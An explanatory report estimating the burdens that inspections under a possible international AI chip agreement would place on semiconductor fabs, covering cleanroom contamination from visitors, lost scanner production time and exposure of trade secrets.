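# What Inspections Would Cost Chip Fabs in Cleanroom Access, Lost Production and Trade Secrets

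## What inspecting a chip fab would involve

A fab (short for fabrication plant) is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. An advanced fab costs $10 billion or more to build, and only a few companies run one. Some researchers have proposed that if governments ever agree to limit the chips that power artificial intelligence (AI), they should send inspectors into the fabs that make those chips. An inspected fab's operator would have to admit outsiders to some of the cleanest rooms on Earth, might have to stop machines that normally run day and night, and would risk revealing its manufacturing methods to people who could pass them to a competitor. How heavy these burdens would be depends mostly on what the inspectors came to do.

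### From blank wafer to chip

According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, a typical Intel fab is 70 feet tall and has four levels. The top level holds fans and filters. The next level down is the cleanroom, where filtered air and controlled entrances keep particles and chemical vapours off the wafers. It contains about 1,200 production machines, called tools. The level below, the sub fab, holds the pumps, transformers and pipes that serve the tools, and the lowest level holds electrical panels and chillers. People in the cleanroom wear full-body "bunny suits". In the sub fab they wear hard hats, safety glasses, gloves and shoe covers, and on the lowest level they wear street clothes with a hard hat and safety glasses. An inspector could therefore see a good part of the building without putting on a bunny suit.

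Entering a fab's cleanroom takes some preparation. Business Insider's *Inside Intel’s AI Chip Factory Where Humans Are the Greatest Threat* (2026) describes producer Olivia Nemec's visit to Intel's site in Hillsboro, Oregon. Intel told Nemec beforehand not to wear deodorant, lotion, hairspray or makeup. The film crew wiped down every piece of equipment, extending the tripod's legs to reach the dust inside. Nemec left an ordinary notebook outside, because paper sheds particles, and took in a special one. Nemec then put on the cleanroom garments in a set order, a process called gowning: a hood, suit and boots that fasten to one another, and two pairs of gloves.

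Most chipmakers allow no more than 10 particles of 100 to 200 nanometres in a cubic metre of cleanroom air, and none larger, according to *How microchips are made* by ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced chip-printing machines. Business Insider reported a looser limit at Intel's Hillsboro site of eight particles bigger than a micron (1,000 nanometres) per cubic metre. Fabs can probably tolerate such differences because wafers are rarely exposed to the room's air. They travel in sealed boxes called FOUPs (front-opening unified pods), which hold up to 25 wafers each. Robotic vehicles carry the boxes from tool to tool on overhead tracks. At Hillsboro, Intel runs 1,700 of these vehicles on more than 27 miles of track through nine connected buildings.

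A wafer goes through mostly the same steps for each layer of the chip. One tool coats it with a light-sensitive film. A scanner, the central machine in the process, then shines light through a mask that carries the layer's pattern at four times its final size. ASML explains that the scanner's optics shrink this pattern onto the wafer, which moves a little after each print until copies cover it. Other tools develop the film, etch away or add material, clean the surface and measure the result. Each tool follows a process recipe, the settings and sequence of steps for that stage. Scanners that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light print the finest layers, and older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners print the rest. IEEE's *Semiconductor device manufacture* reports that a modern advanced chip needs 80 or more passes through these steps.

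Making one chip takes about three months and roughly 2,000 steps, according to Business Insider. The wafer spends most of that time waiting, as an article on fab scheduling at EmbeddedRelated points out. Operators tolerate the queues because an idle tool costs them more than an idle wafer, especially when it is the bottleneck tool, the type whose capacity limits the output of the whole fab.

Because of these queues, a fab that starts 1,000 wafers a day and takes 90 days to finish each one holds 90,000 unfinished wafers at any time, or 3,600 full boxes. An operator who had been making forbidden chips could not easily remove three months of evidence on a day's notice. But a clumsy visitor could also damage the boxes. Chris Auth, an Intel vice president who guided Nemec, valued a single wafer at $50,000 to $500,000, so a full box would be worth $1.25 million to $12.5 million.

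### Why send inspectors, and to do what

AI chips are easiest to count at the fab, because few fabs can make them and the chips scatter once they leave. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes that an international regime track every new chip from fabrication onward and halt production at any fab where this proved impossible. Governments might instead agree to limit the number of chips or to allow only listed designs, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) names on-site inspection as a way to check either rule. None of this is close to happening, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets out a full treaty plan, acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist.

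*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the most systematic list of inspectors' tasks, based on the ways an operator could cheat. The operator could declare every tool truthfully but under-report what the tools produce. To detect this, inspectors could put sensors on the tools or their power supply, track the fab's purchases of materials, and monitor what leaves through the gates. The operator could also hide extra tools inside a declared fab. To find them, inspectors would search the floor for undeclared machines and check the building against its plans for secret rooms.

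Counting the scanners is the simplest task of all. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that the number of lithography machines, or even the floor area, would put an upper bound on a fab's output. The arithmetic is short:

maximum wafers per day = scanners × wafers exposed per hour × 24 ÷ passes per wafer

In an invented example, a fab with ten EUV scanners that each expose 150 wafers an hour can finish at most 1,800 wafers a day if its chip needs 20 EUV passes. If the chip actually needs 25, the maximum is 1,440, and inspectors who assumed 20 would overestimate it by 25%. The operator may prefer to keep the number of passes secret, so inspectors must either accept a loose upper limit or ask for some process data. They also can't tell from the number of scanners which chips the fab makes, since the same scanners can print AI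 chips and phone processors.

To check what a fab is making, inspectors would have to look at chips or records. Wasil and colleagues would let them examine a sample of chips, potentially midway through production, to confirm that the chips contain whatever control features an agreement requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also proposes that experts evaluate the chip designs and test a few finished chips against them, alongside inventory audits, cameras and staff interviews. Inspectors could match the serial numbers of lithography scanners against the manufacturer's sales records, to make sure that a scanner counted in one fab did not turn up again in the next.

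The table below shows what each task would require. "Process data" means recipes, tool settings, measurements and yields (the share of chips that work). The entries are inferences from how a fab operates, and inspectors have not yet tried any of these tasks in a fab under a treaty.

| Task | Cleanroom entry | Stopped tool | Sight of process data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count scanners | Yes | No | No |
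| Confirm serial numbers | Yes | Only if a panel covers the plate | No |
| Look for undeclared tools | Yes, plus a walk through the sub fab | No | No |
| Check the building layout | For one of the four levels | No | No |
| Read production logs | No | No | Yes |
| Examine finished chips | No | No | Chip designs, but not recipes |
| Examine unfinished chips | Not if staff bring the wafers out | No, though the wafers may be lost | Some |
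| Watch what enters and leaves the site | No | No | No |
| Fit sensors to tools | Yes | Probably, during fitting | Wafer counts at least |
| Examine a scanner's interior | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Most of the tasks in the table can be done while the tools are running. Several useful ones don't require a cleanroom suit, and reading logs, which exposes the most process data, can be done in an office. An operator who worried more about visitors than about disclosure would therefore choose a very different inspection from an operator who worried more about disclosure.

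### A count and a strip-down

The gap between the table's first row and its last deserves a closer look, because "inspecting the scanners" could mean either.

Inspectors could count tools by eye while walking through the cleanroom. At an Intel fab, the cleanroom is an open hall, and the tools are hard to overlook because Intel describes them as up to two storeys tall, with some costing over $100 million. Inspectors would also know where to find the lithography equipment, because Intel keeps it on its own side of the building, over an extra-thick floor that shields it from vibration. They might do part of the count from the sub fab, where nobody needs a bunny suit. Intel's *A Sneak Peek at How Factories Work* (2023) shows support machines for EUV scanners there. The count would probably need only an escort and a couple of hours, and production would continue throughout.

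Even so, the walk still exposes some secrets. When a journalist from TechFinitive toured Intel's fabs in Arizona, Intel sent two written messages, on top of the spoken warnings, forbidding the visitor to name any machines. Intel's use of ASML's EUV scanners is public knowledge, but the company evidently wants to keep secret the full list of its tools and how many it has of each. An inspector who comes to count scanners will walk past many of those other tools.

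An EUV scanner works in a vacuum because air absorbs its light, and it steers that light with mirrors that contamination can spoil. To inspect the inside, engineers would have to take the scanner out of production, let air in, close it up again, pump it down and requalify it, which means running tests until they are satisfied that it is fit to resume work. If the scanners are the bottleneck, the whole fab loses output while one is down. The inspectors would also see the trade secrets of ASML, which makes the scanner but does not operate the fab and may never have agreed to the visit. Baker considers the direct examination of chip-making machines only in a footnote, and expects it to be technically harder and more disruptive than checking the chips, and possibly more revealing.

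It is unclear what inspectors would gain from taking a scanner apart. The pattern of a chip is on the mask, so the inside of a scanner shows little about which chips it has printed. Taking it apart could reveal that the operator had moved the working parts to a secret fab and left only the housing. But inspectors could detect this more cheaply by watching boxes of wafers go in and out, or by measuring the electricity the machine draws. Opening a machine may be the only way to settle a few cases, and a sensible agreement would keep such cases rare.

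### Three burdens, each in two parts

Letting inspectors into a cleanroom routinely involves training, gowning and escorting them, cleaning instruments, and inconveniencing staff who have to work around them. In rare cases, an inspector could accidentally cause a large loss by bringing in something that spoils wafers or contaminates a tool, or by knocking over a box worth several million dollars.

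Lost production is the output the fab would have made without the inspection. Operators aim for high utilization, the share of a tool's available time spent processing wafers, so an hour's stop at a bottleneck tool usually loses an hour of production that can't be recovered. A stop may lose nothing if the tool has enough slack to catch up. Occasionally, a stopped tool doesn't return to within its limits when restarted, and requalifying it takes days while wafers pile up in front of it.

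To protect trade secrets during an inspection, a fab would routinely cover screens, plan the inspector's route, black out columns in logs, and pay lawyers to agree on what the inspector may write down. In rare cases, a leak could let a competitor copy a process that took years and billions of dollars to develop. The fab could not reverse a leak the way it can replace wafers or repair a tool, and it may not find out for years that a rival has the recipe.

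A single figure for "the cost of inspection" would hide the difference between routine costs and rare losses. Routine costs rise in proportion to the number of visits, and an operator would know them quite well after a year of inspections. The rare losses depend on a probability that nobody has measured. If one visit in 10,000 led to a loss of $100 million, the average would be $10,000 a visit, which sounds tolerable, but one operator would suffer the whole loss. The remedies also differ. A fee or a subsidy can cover routine costs, while the rare losses require rules about what inspectors may touch and see, and somebody to accept liability.

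### The closest precedent, and the evidence

Operators of uranium enrichment plants have faced much the same combination of worries. A centrifuge plant raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from the 0.7% found in nature to the 3 to 5% that most power reactors need. The plant feeds a uranium gas into tall cylinders that spin at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift toward the wall, and the gas near the axis comes out very slightly enriched. Because each machine does so little, operators link hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade, inside a large room known as a cascade hall. The plants are inspected because the same machines can go on to make material for bombs. But the operators also had secrets to protect in the materials, bearings and manufacture of the spinning rotors, which were valuable to competitors and far more valuable to a government that wanted a weapon. Inspectors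 eventually obtained limited access to the cascade halls, on terms meant to keep them from learning how the machines were designed.

There is no known account of a treaty inspection of a chip fab, so the evidence on cleanroom access, lost production and trade secrets is all indirect. Experiments have measured the particles that people shed in cleanrooms. Production models, along with power cuts and earthquakes that have stopped real fabs, give an idea of what lost time costs. Court cases over stolen trade secrets show what chipmakers try to hide and how it leaks. The customer audits and government checks that fabs already undergo show what operators will accept. Other evidence comes from decades of inspections at centrifuge plants and from a few estimates of what inspecting the AI chip industry would cost.

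## Experiments on how much contamination visitors bring

People are the main source of particles in a working cleanroom, because filters remove almost everything from the incoming air. The particles come from people's skin, clothing and breath, and from objects they carry in. *The LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ) radioactivity and cleanliness control programs* (2020) describes a physics cleanroom where particle counters ran with and without staff present. Dust from outdoors was negligible compared with what the staff brought in. Endo, Sasaki and Fukumori (2024), in *Study on Human Particle Generation and Motion Analysis during Operation*, describe workers as still the main source in chip factories, even after automation has reduced their number.

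How much a visitor matters depends on how clean the room has to be. The international standard, ISO 14644-1, grades cleanrooms by the number of particles allowed in a cubic metre of air:

maximum particles of a given size or larger = 10^class × (0.1 ÷ size in µm)^2.08

Each step up in class allows ten times as many particles. For class 3, the formula gives eight particles of 1 micron (µm) or more, the limit that Business Insider reported at Hillsboro. ASML's limit corresponds to class 1, which is 100 times stricter. Many documents still use an older American scale that counts particles per cubic foot, and MKS's *Cleanroom Ultra-clean Air Delivery* lists the equivalents.

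### A person in a box

To measure how much one person sheds, researchers use a body box, a cabin about the size of a shower cubicle. Filtered air enters through the ceiling and leaves through the floor. With nobody inside, the air is almost free of particles, so nearly everything a counter picks up in the exhaust must come from the person in the cabin and their clothes. The calculation is simple:

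particles shed per minute = particles per cubic metre of exhaust air × cubic metres of air per minute

Dastex, a German company that sells cleanroom garments, built a body box with a floor of 1.2 by 1.2 metres. *Human source of contamination* (Moschner) reports that 13 people stood still and walked on the spot in it in their own clothes while counters sampled the air leaving the box. Most of them later repeated both activities in a cotton jogging suit, then with a cleanroom lab coat over the suit, and finally with a full coverall over the suit, plus a hood, knee-high boots, gloves and a mask. The table gives the averages for particles 0.5 µm or larger.

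| Clothing | Standing, per minute | Walking, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Street clothes | 86,000 | 1.77 million |
| Cotton jogging suit | 870,000 | 35 million |
| Lab coat over jogging suit | 330,000 | 6.3 million |
| Coverall, hood and boots over jogging suit | 29,000 | 106,000 |

These figures are extrapolations. The counters sampled only a small part of the exhaust, and Dastex multiplied their counts by about 470. That works well enough for large counts, but the figure of 331 particles a minute of 5 µm or more from a person standing in a coverall is based on an average of 0.7 particles counted a minute.

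Dastex has an interest in showing that its products work, and its choice of baseline makes the coverall look more effective. It reports that the coverall cut the walking rate to 0.3% of the initial level, but the initial level was that of the cotton jogging suit, which sheds about 20 times as much as ordinary clothes. Compared with street clothes, the coverall cut the walking rate by a factor of 17 and the standing rate by a factor of three. This comparison slightly understates the coverall's effect, because the wearers still had the cotton suit on underneath. Among people walking in street clothes, the heaviest shedder gave off 20 times as many particles as the lightest, and one person's rate varied eightfold depending on what they wore.

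*Airborne particle and microbiological human emission rate investigation for cleanroom clothing combinations* (Romano, Milani and Joppolo, 2020) compared seven sets of cleanroom garments at the Politecnico di Milano. One man wore each set for ten 12-minute runs, standing, moving his arms, bending his knees and walking on the spot. When he walked, he emitted about 4,300 particles a minute in the best set and 51,000 in the worst (converted from rates per second). These rates are lower than the Dastex figure, perhaps because he barely moved his legs when walking in the small cabin. For the larger movements, some sets let out 10 to 30 times fewer particles than others.

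Factors other than the fabric also mattered. Two of the reusable sets used the same cloth, but during knee bends one released 27,000 particles a minute and the other 300,000. The second set had a wide opening at the face and a front zip, and the man wore cotton under it instead of polyester. Romano and colleagues think vigorous movement pumps air around inside the suit and pushes it out through the openings. The two sets had also been sterilized differently, so the experiment can't separate all the causes.

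*Particle and bacterial colony emissions from garments and humans in pharmaceutical cleanrooms* (Meng, Shiue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports its highest emission rate, 655,000 particles a minute, for knee bends in a two-piece garment that had been washed 100 times. An inspector who crouches to read a serial number makes the same movement. Two-piece garments released 2 to 3.5 times as many 0.5 µm particles as one-piece garments.

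Such exercises are hard to compare between laboratories because two people told to swing an arm will swing it differently. To address this, Endo and colleagues filmed simulated cleanroom work with motion-capture cameras and compared the particle count with the actual intensity of the movement. They also counted particles from the breath separately from those shed by the body.

The Dastex number for a walking person in a coverall falls in the middle of the range of other measurements. Romano and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment that found 40,000 particles a minute from a person sitting and 180,000 from one walking on the spot. At the high end, *Microorganisms in Confined Habitats* cites work in which cleanroom clothing only halved the emission, from 2.1 million to 1 million a minute. Many guides still repeat P. R. Austin's figures, which are more than 50 years old, and Dastex ran its study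 partly because so little other data existed.

### Getting dressed

Part of the spread in these results comes from how well the clothing closes, so fabs are strict about gowning. IBM's instructions (2019) require entrants to clean their shoes in a machine, put on a cap, rinse their mouths with water, and wash their hands and dry them under moving air before they touch a suit. They then put on a veil over the nose and mouth, and then gloves, so that bare fingers never touch the clean garments.

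The hood goes on next, then the jumpsuit, whose top half must not touch the floor, and finally the boots, which snap to the back of the trouser legs. Before going in, everyone checks in a mirror that the zip and snaps are closed, no hair is showing and the gloves are not torn. The badge goes on the upper arm, where it will not catch on tools or wafers. IBM relaxes some of these rules for less sensitive areas, including the wafer-polishing area. People entering there can skip the cap, the mouth rinse and the hand-washing, so an inspector's preparation would depend partly on which tools were on the inspection list.

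MobileSyrup reported from a press tour of Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona that regular staff can gown in under five minutes. The visitors took longer and wore their suits for 30 minutes at most. Staff must remove everything and gown again whenever they leave, even for lunch or the washroom. MySmartPrice's *Inside Intel Fab 52* reports that trained employees checked every seam and closure on the visitors, and that masks had to cover even stubble.

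Training need not take long. Colorado School of Mines (2023) expects its cleanroom course, including tests, to take about 30 minutes. If an inspector also needs 15 minutes to dress and goes in twice, before and after lunch, preparation takes an hour on the first day and half an hour on each later day. Escorts probably cost the fab more, because they must stay for the whole visit. AnandTech's *A Visit to Intel's D1X Fab* recounts that guests on a tour of another Intel fab had to stay with their chaperones at all times and touch nothing.

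Some precautions have better evidence behind them than others. 鹿村, in *CPC稼働時の差圧と担保できるクリーン度の関係を明示する為の模擬操作実施と解析*, found that the particle count in a Japanese cell-processing room rose markedly when people walked in straight after dressing, and rose less if they first stood still for a minute. That wait would be easy to require of inspectors. *Demystifying dust contamination in quantum optics labs* (2024) reports that a lab coat and hood cut a worker's dust about tenfold, but that sticky floor mats made no difference to the overall particle level in an optics laboratory.

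### Cameras, tablets and seals

Inspectors would want to bring in equipment to record what they see, and might want to attach seals that show whether anyone has moved or opened a machine. Fabs already have procedures for bringing in such items. *AggieFab Gowning Procedure* (Teimouri and Malhotra, 2021) gives the rules at Texas A&M University's fab. The facility manager must approve each item. Its owner unpacks it outside, because cardboard, foam, wood and ordinary paper are forbidden, and wipes it down with alcohol. The owner then moves it from bench to bench through the gowning room while dressing.

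Business Insider's film crew managed this at Hillsboro with far more equipment than an inspector would need. IBM lets staff clip a phone to the outside of the suit, so electronics in themselves are not the problem. A fanless tablet with a smooth case should be easy to clean. A laptop is worse because its fan blows air out of an interior that nobody can wipe.

Seals may be more awkward, because an adhesive seal usually has a backing that someone has to peel off, and its glue can give off vapour. Particle counts in the optics laboratory rose considerably when somebody tore paper, so a paper backing would be a bad choice. A metal or plastic seal that clips shut would avoid both problems. ISO 14644-14 sets out how to judge from particle counts whether equipment is fit for a cleanroom. An inspectorate could have each model of camera, tablet and seal tested once under that standard, instead of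 arguing about it at every inspection.

A fab could also keep a set of the inspectors' instruments, such as a camera, permanently inside the cleanroom, so that they wouldn't need cleaning for each visit. But the operator could tamper with them between visits, so the inspectors would need to lock or seal them away.

### Vapours

Particle filters do not stop gases. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2024) lists unwanted vapours, which the industry calls airborne molecular contamination, alongside airborne particles as a cause of lost chips. Acids, ammonia and solvents can react on a wafer's surface or stick to it, and the deposits may grow while the wafer waits for its next step. Fabs greatly reduced the particle problem by moving from open cassettes to closed FOUPs, but the move made vapours matter more. *Defectivity and Yield Impact From the AMC Inside the FOUP* (2017)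 discusses how vapours and particles immediately around the wafer interact and cause devices to fail.

Much of this vapour comes from the manufacturing processes. Visitors can add to it with perfume and lotion, which is one reason Intel forbids them. The body-box studies above do not measure vapours, so they don't show how much a visitor wearing aftershave would add. Inspectors could easily follow the rule, though, and a fab would have little reason to relax it.

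### Two inspectors and two escorts

Two inspectors and two escorts walking through a cleanroom in full coveralls would add about 425,000 particles of 0.5 µm or more per minute, at the Dastex rate of 106,000 per person. Chipmakers don't usually publish how many people are in the cleanroom at once, so the next table uses three invented headcounts, with half the staff walking and half standing. The last column shows the result if the inspectors, but not the escorts, shed five times the normal amount because their suits fit badly or they move clumsily. That is pessimistic but possible, given how much people and garments varied in the experiments.

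| Staff present | Particles from staff, per minute | Added by the party | Added if the inspectors shed five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4 million | 31% | 94% |
| 100 | 6.8 million | 6% | 19% |
| 300 | 20 million | 2% | 6% |

The percentages depend much more on the number of staff than on which laboratory's emission rate is right, because a higher rate raises the staff's total along with the visitors'. Four more people are a noticeable addition in a highly automated fab with few people on the floor. If the escorts would have been working in the cleanroom anyway, only the two inspectors are extra.

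The same figures give a rough idea of the effect on the air. Hu and Shiue (2016), in *Validation and application of the personnel factor for the garment*, use the simplest formula, in which the concentration equals the particles released per second divided by the airflow per second. A hypothetical cleanroom of 20,000 square metres, with air descending at 0.3 metres a second, receives 360,000 cubic metres of air a minute. At Dastex's rate, four people walking release about 129,000 particles of 1 µm or more in that minute. They would raise the average concentration by 0.4 particles per cubic metre, compared with Hillsboro's limit of eight.

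But the formula assumes that the air mixes completely. Fabs try to prevent mixing by blowing the air straight down, so that it carries particles out through the floor. If one walker's particles stayed within a column of descending air 1.2 metres square, that column would hold about 1,200 particles of 1 µm or more per cubic metre, 150 times the limit. The air a few metres away might be unaffected.

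Experiments support this picture of a column of dirty air around a person in a clean room. 長塚 (2025), in *垂直方向式及び水平方向式クリーンブースにおける清浄度特性*, used a pump to imitate particles leaking from a worker's hood and mask. When air flowed downward, two of the three measuring points stayed clean and the third showed a slight effect. When it flowed sideways, the particles reached two of the three. In the optics laboratory, which had filtered air blowing over its workbench, the counters could detect a person's dust only at close range and over long periods. The route of an inspection therefore matters more than the number of inspectors. Four people in an aisle are probably less of a risk than one person leaning over an exposed wafer.

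### From a particle to a ruined chip

However, FOUPs mean that wafers are rarely exposed. When a box reaches a tool, it docks against a port, the two doors open together, and a robot lifts the wafer into the tool's own filtered air or vacuum. A plastic box or a steel panel separates the wafers from an inspector in the aisle. *Any Light Particle Search II* (2013) gives some idea of how well an inner enclosure works, though in a physics laboratory. The cleanroom had 200 particles per cubic foot, while the enclosure around the laser table had none or one, even in front of a worker's hand reaching in.

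To turn a body-box count into a loss, an operator would need two more numbers:

chips lost = particles shed × share that land on an exposed wafer × share of those that ruin a chip

The experiments measure only how many particles people shed. In two hours, the party of four would shed about 51 million particles of 0.5 µm or more. If one in a million of those reaches a wafer, and one in ten of those that do ruins a chip, the visit would ruin about five chips. If only one in a billion reaches a wafer, it would take about 200 such visits to ruin one chip. Nobody seems to have measured the share that reaches a wafer when visitors enter a production fab, and it must differ enormously between an aisle and an open machine.

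The counters also miss many of the particles that matter most. The smallest particles Dastex counted were 0.5 µm, and the Milan counter started at 0.3 µm, while the finest features on an advanced chip are tens of times smaller. IEEE warns that smaller defects become harmful as chips shrink. Body boxes are good for comparing suits and movements, but a fab manager could not use them to work out how many wafers the fab would lose to a walk-through.

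Once someone opens a tool, its enclosure no longer protects what is inside. In the optics laboratory, opening a single curtain raised the particle count, and dust entered at once when the researchers switched off the filter unit. The air was clean again within tens of seconds of switching the unit back on. Dust that settles on surfaces, as some did in the LUX-ZEPLIN cleanroom, is harder to remove. Inside a production tool, it could remain until the next wafer arrives, so engineers have to clean and requalify the tool before using it again.

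Fabs still open their tools for maintenance, and their staff know how to clean up afterwards. IBM even lets technicians take off their vinyl gloves for some of this work if the gloves get in the way. An inspector who needed to see inside a tool could wait until it was opened for maintenance, stand back from the opening, and ask the technician to hold the camera.

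## Production models and real stoppages as measures of lost output

Inspecting a tool during maintenance would also save the operator money, because the tool is already down and the inspection causes no further loss of output. Stopping a tool that is processing wafers may cost the fab hundreds of thousands of dollars an hour or nothing, depending mostly on how much spare time the tool has.

### How a tool spends its week

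Fabs record what each tool is doing under an industry standard called SEMI E10. INFICON's *Improve Fab Cycle Time by Tracking the Right Equipment Reliability Metrics* uses its categories to explain why some stops hurt more than others. (INFICON sells sensors and software to fabs.) A tool is productive while it processes wafers, and on standby when it could process wafers but has none to work on. Scheduled downtime is planned maintenance, and unscheduled downtime is mostly breakdowns. Two smaller categories cover engineering trials and periods when the fab does not plan to run the tool. Utilization counts only the first two states:

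utilization = productive hours ÷ (productive hours + standby hours)

In INFICON's example, a tool is down for 10% of the 168 hours in a week, or 16.8 hours, which leaves 151.2 usable hours. If it processes wafers for 126 of those hours, it is on standby for the other 25.2 and its utilization is 83%.

Downtime of 10% is about right for a new scanner. ASML's latest type, High-NA EUV, which prints finer detail than standard EUV, was available 84% of the time in July 2026, according to van Gerven (2026), in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*. ASML was aiming for 90% in the last quarter of the year and 93% in the longer term. Standard EUV scanners had a worse record when they were new. Cutress (2019), in *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*, gives an average of about 75%, or 85% for customers who put off updates. People still quote those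 figures, but they are out of date.

Standby time may look like waste, but it keeps queues short. For a single tool with fairly irregular arrivals and processing times, INFICON gives this rule:

time spent at the tool ÷ processing time = 1 ÷ (1 − utilization)

At 83% utilization, a step that needs one hour of processing takes six hours, five of them in the queue. If the fab could turn all 16.8 hours of downtime into standby, utilization would fall to 75% and the step would take four hours.

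Inspections would have the opposite effect on the tool. The next table extends INFICON's case to a tool that inspectors stop every week, while the fab still needs 126 hours of work from it.

| Extra hours stopped each week | Usable hours left | Utilization | Time to complete a one-hour step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 151.2 | 83% | 6 hours |
| 4 | 147.2 | 86% | 7 hours |
| 8 | 143.2 | 88% | 8 hours |
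| 16 | 135.2 | 93% | 15 hours |
| 24 | 127.2 | 99% | 106 hours |

The first four hours add about an hour to the wait, and the last eight add nearly four days. Beyond 25.2 hours the tool can't do all its work, and the queue grows until the fab starts fewer wafers. These are long-run averages for a stop that recurs every week, so one visit would not produce them. They also depend on how irregular the work is. INFICON's fuller version of the rule is:

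time spent at the tool ÷ processing time = 1 + utilization ÷ (1 − utilization) × variability

Variability is zero if wafers arrive at regular intervals and always take the same time to process, and it is one in the simple case above. If it were one half, an eight-hour weekly stop would raise the ratio from 3.5 to 4.7, instead of from 6 to 8.3.

INFICON estimates that a second tool able to do the same job cuts the time wafers spend at a step by about half, and that a third cuts it by another quarter. But spare tools help only if they don't all stop together. In one fab with four coating tools, two were down for the same two days, and wafers spent up to 3.2 days at a step that takes 1.3 hours. Inspectors who want to see several identical tools should therefore inspect them one at a time.

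### When a fab can make up a lost hour

After a single stop, a tool with spare time works through the wafers that piled up. If work keeps arriving at the usual rate, a simple calculation gives the time this takes:

usable hours needed to catch up = hours stopped × utilization ÷ (1 − utilization)

The tool in INFICON's case would need 40 usable hours to recover from an eight-hour stop. Some wafers would reach the next step late, but the fab would probably finish as many by the end of the month as it would have without the stop. At 98% utilization, recovery would take 392 usable hours, or more than two weeks. A bottleneck tool that already runs whenever it can will never catch up, so the fab will finish fewer wafers that year.

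Scanners are a plausible bottleneck in 2026 because chipmakers can't easily get more of them. In a results interview, ASML (2026) said that its memory-chip customers had sold all they could make that year, and that it expected chip supply to fall short of demand for the foreseeable future. By July, ASML (2026) had capacity for about 65 standard EUV scanners that year and planned to increase it by 30% in 2027. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI* (2026) reported in October that demand still exceeded supply. A fab that lost scanner time to inspections would have to wait for another machine.

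Strong demand does not prove that scanners limit output in every fab. *Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (Chen, 2023) uses figures that ASML presented at a conference to estimate that EUV scanners averaged 904 wafers a day by the end of 2022. That is fewer than 40 an hour, although the machines' reported speeds were 120 to 180 an hour. Chen offers two main explanations. The scanners may have run slowly because fabs were using more light on each wafer to avoid random defects, or they may have been idle more than 60% of the time.

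Which explanation is right matters to inspectors, because a slow scanner may still be the bottleneck, while one that is idle most of the time has plenty of time to catch up after a stop. Chen's estimate is also rough. It rests on five published totals, joined by a type of curve that can pass exactly through any five points, and it includes machines that were doing research. It also predates most of the surge in demand for AI chips. The best way to find out whether a stop would reduce output is to ask the fab for the scanner's recent utilization, though the operator may regard that figure as confidential.

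### What an hour at a scanner is worth

If the scanner is the bottleneck, the loss is:

loss = hours stopped × wafer passes per hour ÷ passes per finished wafer × margin per wafer

A pass is one trip through the scanner, and a wafer makes one pass for each pattern the scanner prints on it. The margin is the wafer's selling price minus what the fab saves by not making it, such as the cost of the blank wafer and the chemicals. Wages and the cost of the building don't count as savings, because the operator pays them anyway.

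ASML raised the speed of its current standard EUV scanner, the NXE:3800E, from 220 to 230 wafers an hour in 2026. Chen's example of an advanced chip has 15 EUV layers, each of which takes at least one pass. For the value of a wafer, Edwards Vacuum's *Semiconductor Fab recovers more than 1,400 hours of process tool time* quotes a 2020 think-tank estimate of $17,000. Using that in place of the margin, one hour costs:

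230 ÷ 15 × $17,000 ≈ $261,000

The result is only as good as the inputs, and the next table changes one at a time.

| Changed input | Loss per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $261,000 |
| 33 passes per wafer instead of 15 | $118,000 |
| 57 passes per wafer | $69,000 |
| 904 wafers a day, the late-2022 average | $43,000 |
| A margin of $50,000 per wafer | $767,000 |

Chen got the higher pass counts by trying to reconcile the number of exposures with the number of wafers that chipmakers were thought to be producing. If those counts are right, fabs expose many layers several times. The $50,000 figure is the low end of the range that Intel's Chris Auth gave Business Insider. It may include the profit on finished chips, which a company that only makes chips for others would not earn.

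The speed of 230 wafers an hour is probably too high for many fabs. Van Gerven reports that the same scanner's earlier rating of 220 assumed an exposure dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. A process that needs a larger dose exposes fewer wafers an hour, so each lost hour costs less. But the $17,000 figure dates from 2020, and the newest chips probably sell for more.

Some of the loss may also not carry through to the fab's final output. McKinsey's *Need to boost semiconductor fab efficiency?* reports that, in the firm's consulting work, 70 to 80% of an improvement in availability at bottleneck tools carries through to the effectiveness of the whole fab. If losses carry through in the same proportion, the $261,000 loss would fall to between $183,000 and $209,000. However, McKinsey was writing mainly about older fabs and gives no data to support the percentages.

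The price of an EUV scanner is a poor guide to the cost of stopping it, because the operator has already spent that money and does not lose it again during a stoppage. ASML sold 44 standard EUV scanners in 2025 for €10.4 billion, an average of €237 million each (ASML, 2025). Spread over five years of continuous use, that is about €5,400 an hour. Adding this hourly figure to the lost margin would count the same cost twice.

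Stopping a cheaper tool can still be expensive. ASML sold 131 immersion DUV scanners, which print through a thin layer of water, for an average of €79 million each. One model exposes 295 wafers an hour, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*. If each wafer needed 40 passes through such machines (an invented number) and they were the bottleneck, stopping one for an hour would cost $125,000. That is nearly half the cost of stopping the EUV scanner, which is three times the price.

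High-NA scanners could be the most expensive to stop. The four that ASML sold in 2025 brought in an average of €289 million each, while Nenni (2026), in *ASML High-NA EUV is Not Ready for High-Volume Production*, puts the price at $350 million to $400 million. Van Gerven reports that the latest model reached 135 wafers an hour in acceptance tests, below the 175 in ASML's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). But a wafer may need very few High-NA passes, because chipmakers told ASML that one High-NA pass can replace three ordinary EUV exposures. If each wafer needed only three High-NA passes, a stopped hour would cost $765,000 at 135 wafers an hour.

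A fab can avoid much of that loss if another machine can take over the work. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel has qualified certain layers of one process on both High-NA and standard EUV scanners. Intel could move those layers to a standard scanner while a High-NA scanner was being inspected, if it had a standard one to spare.

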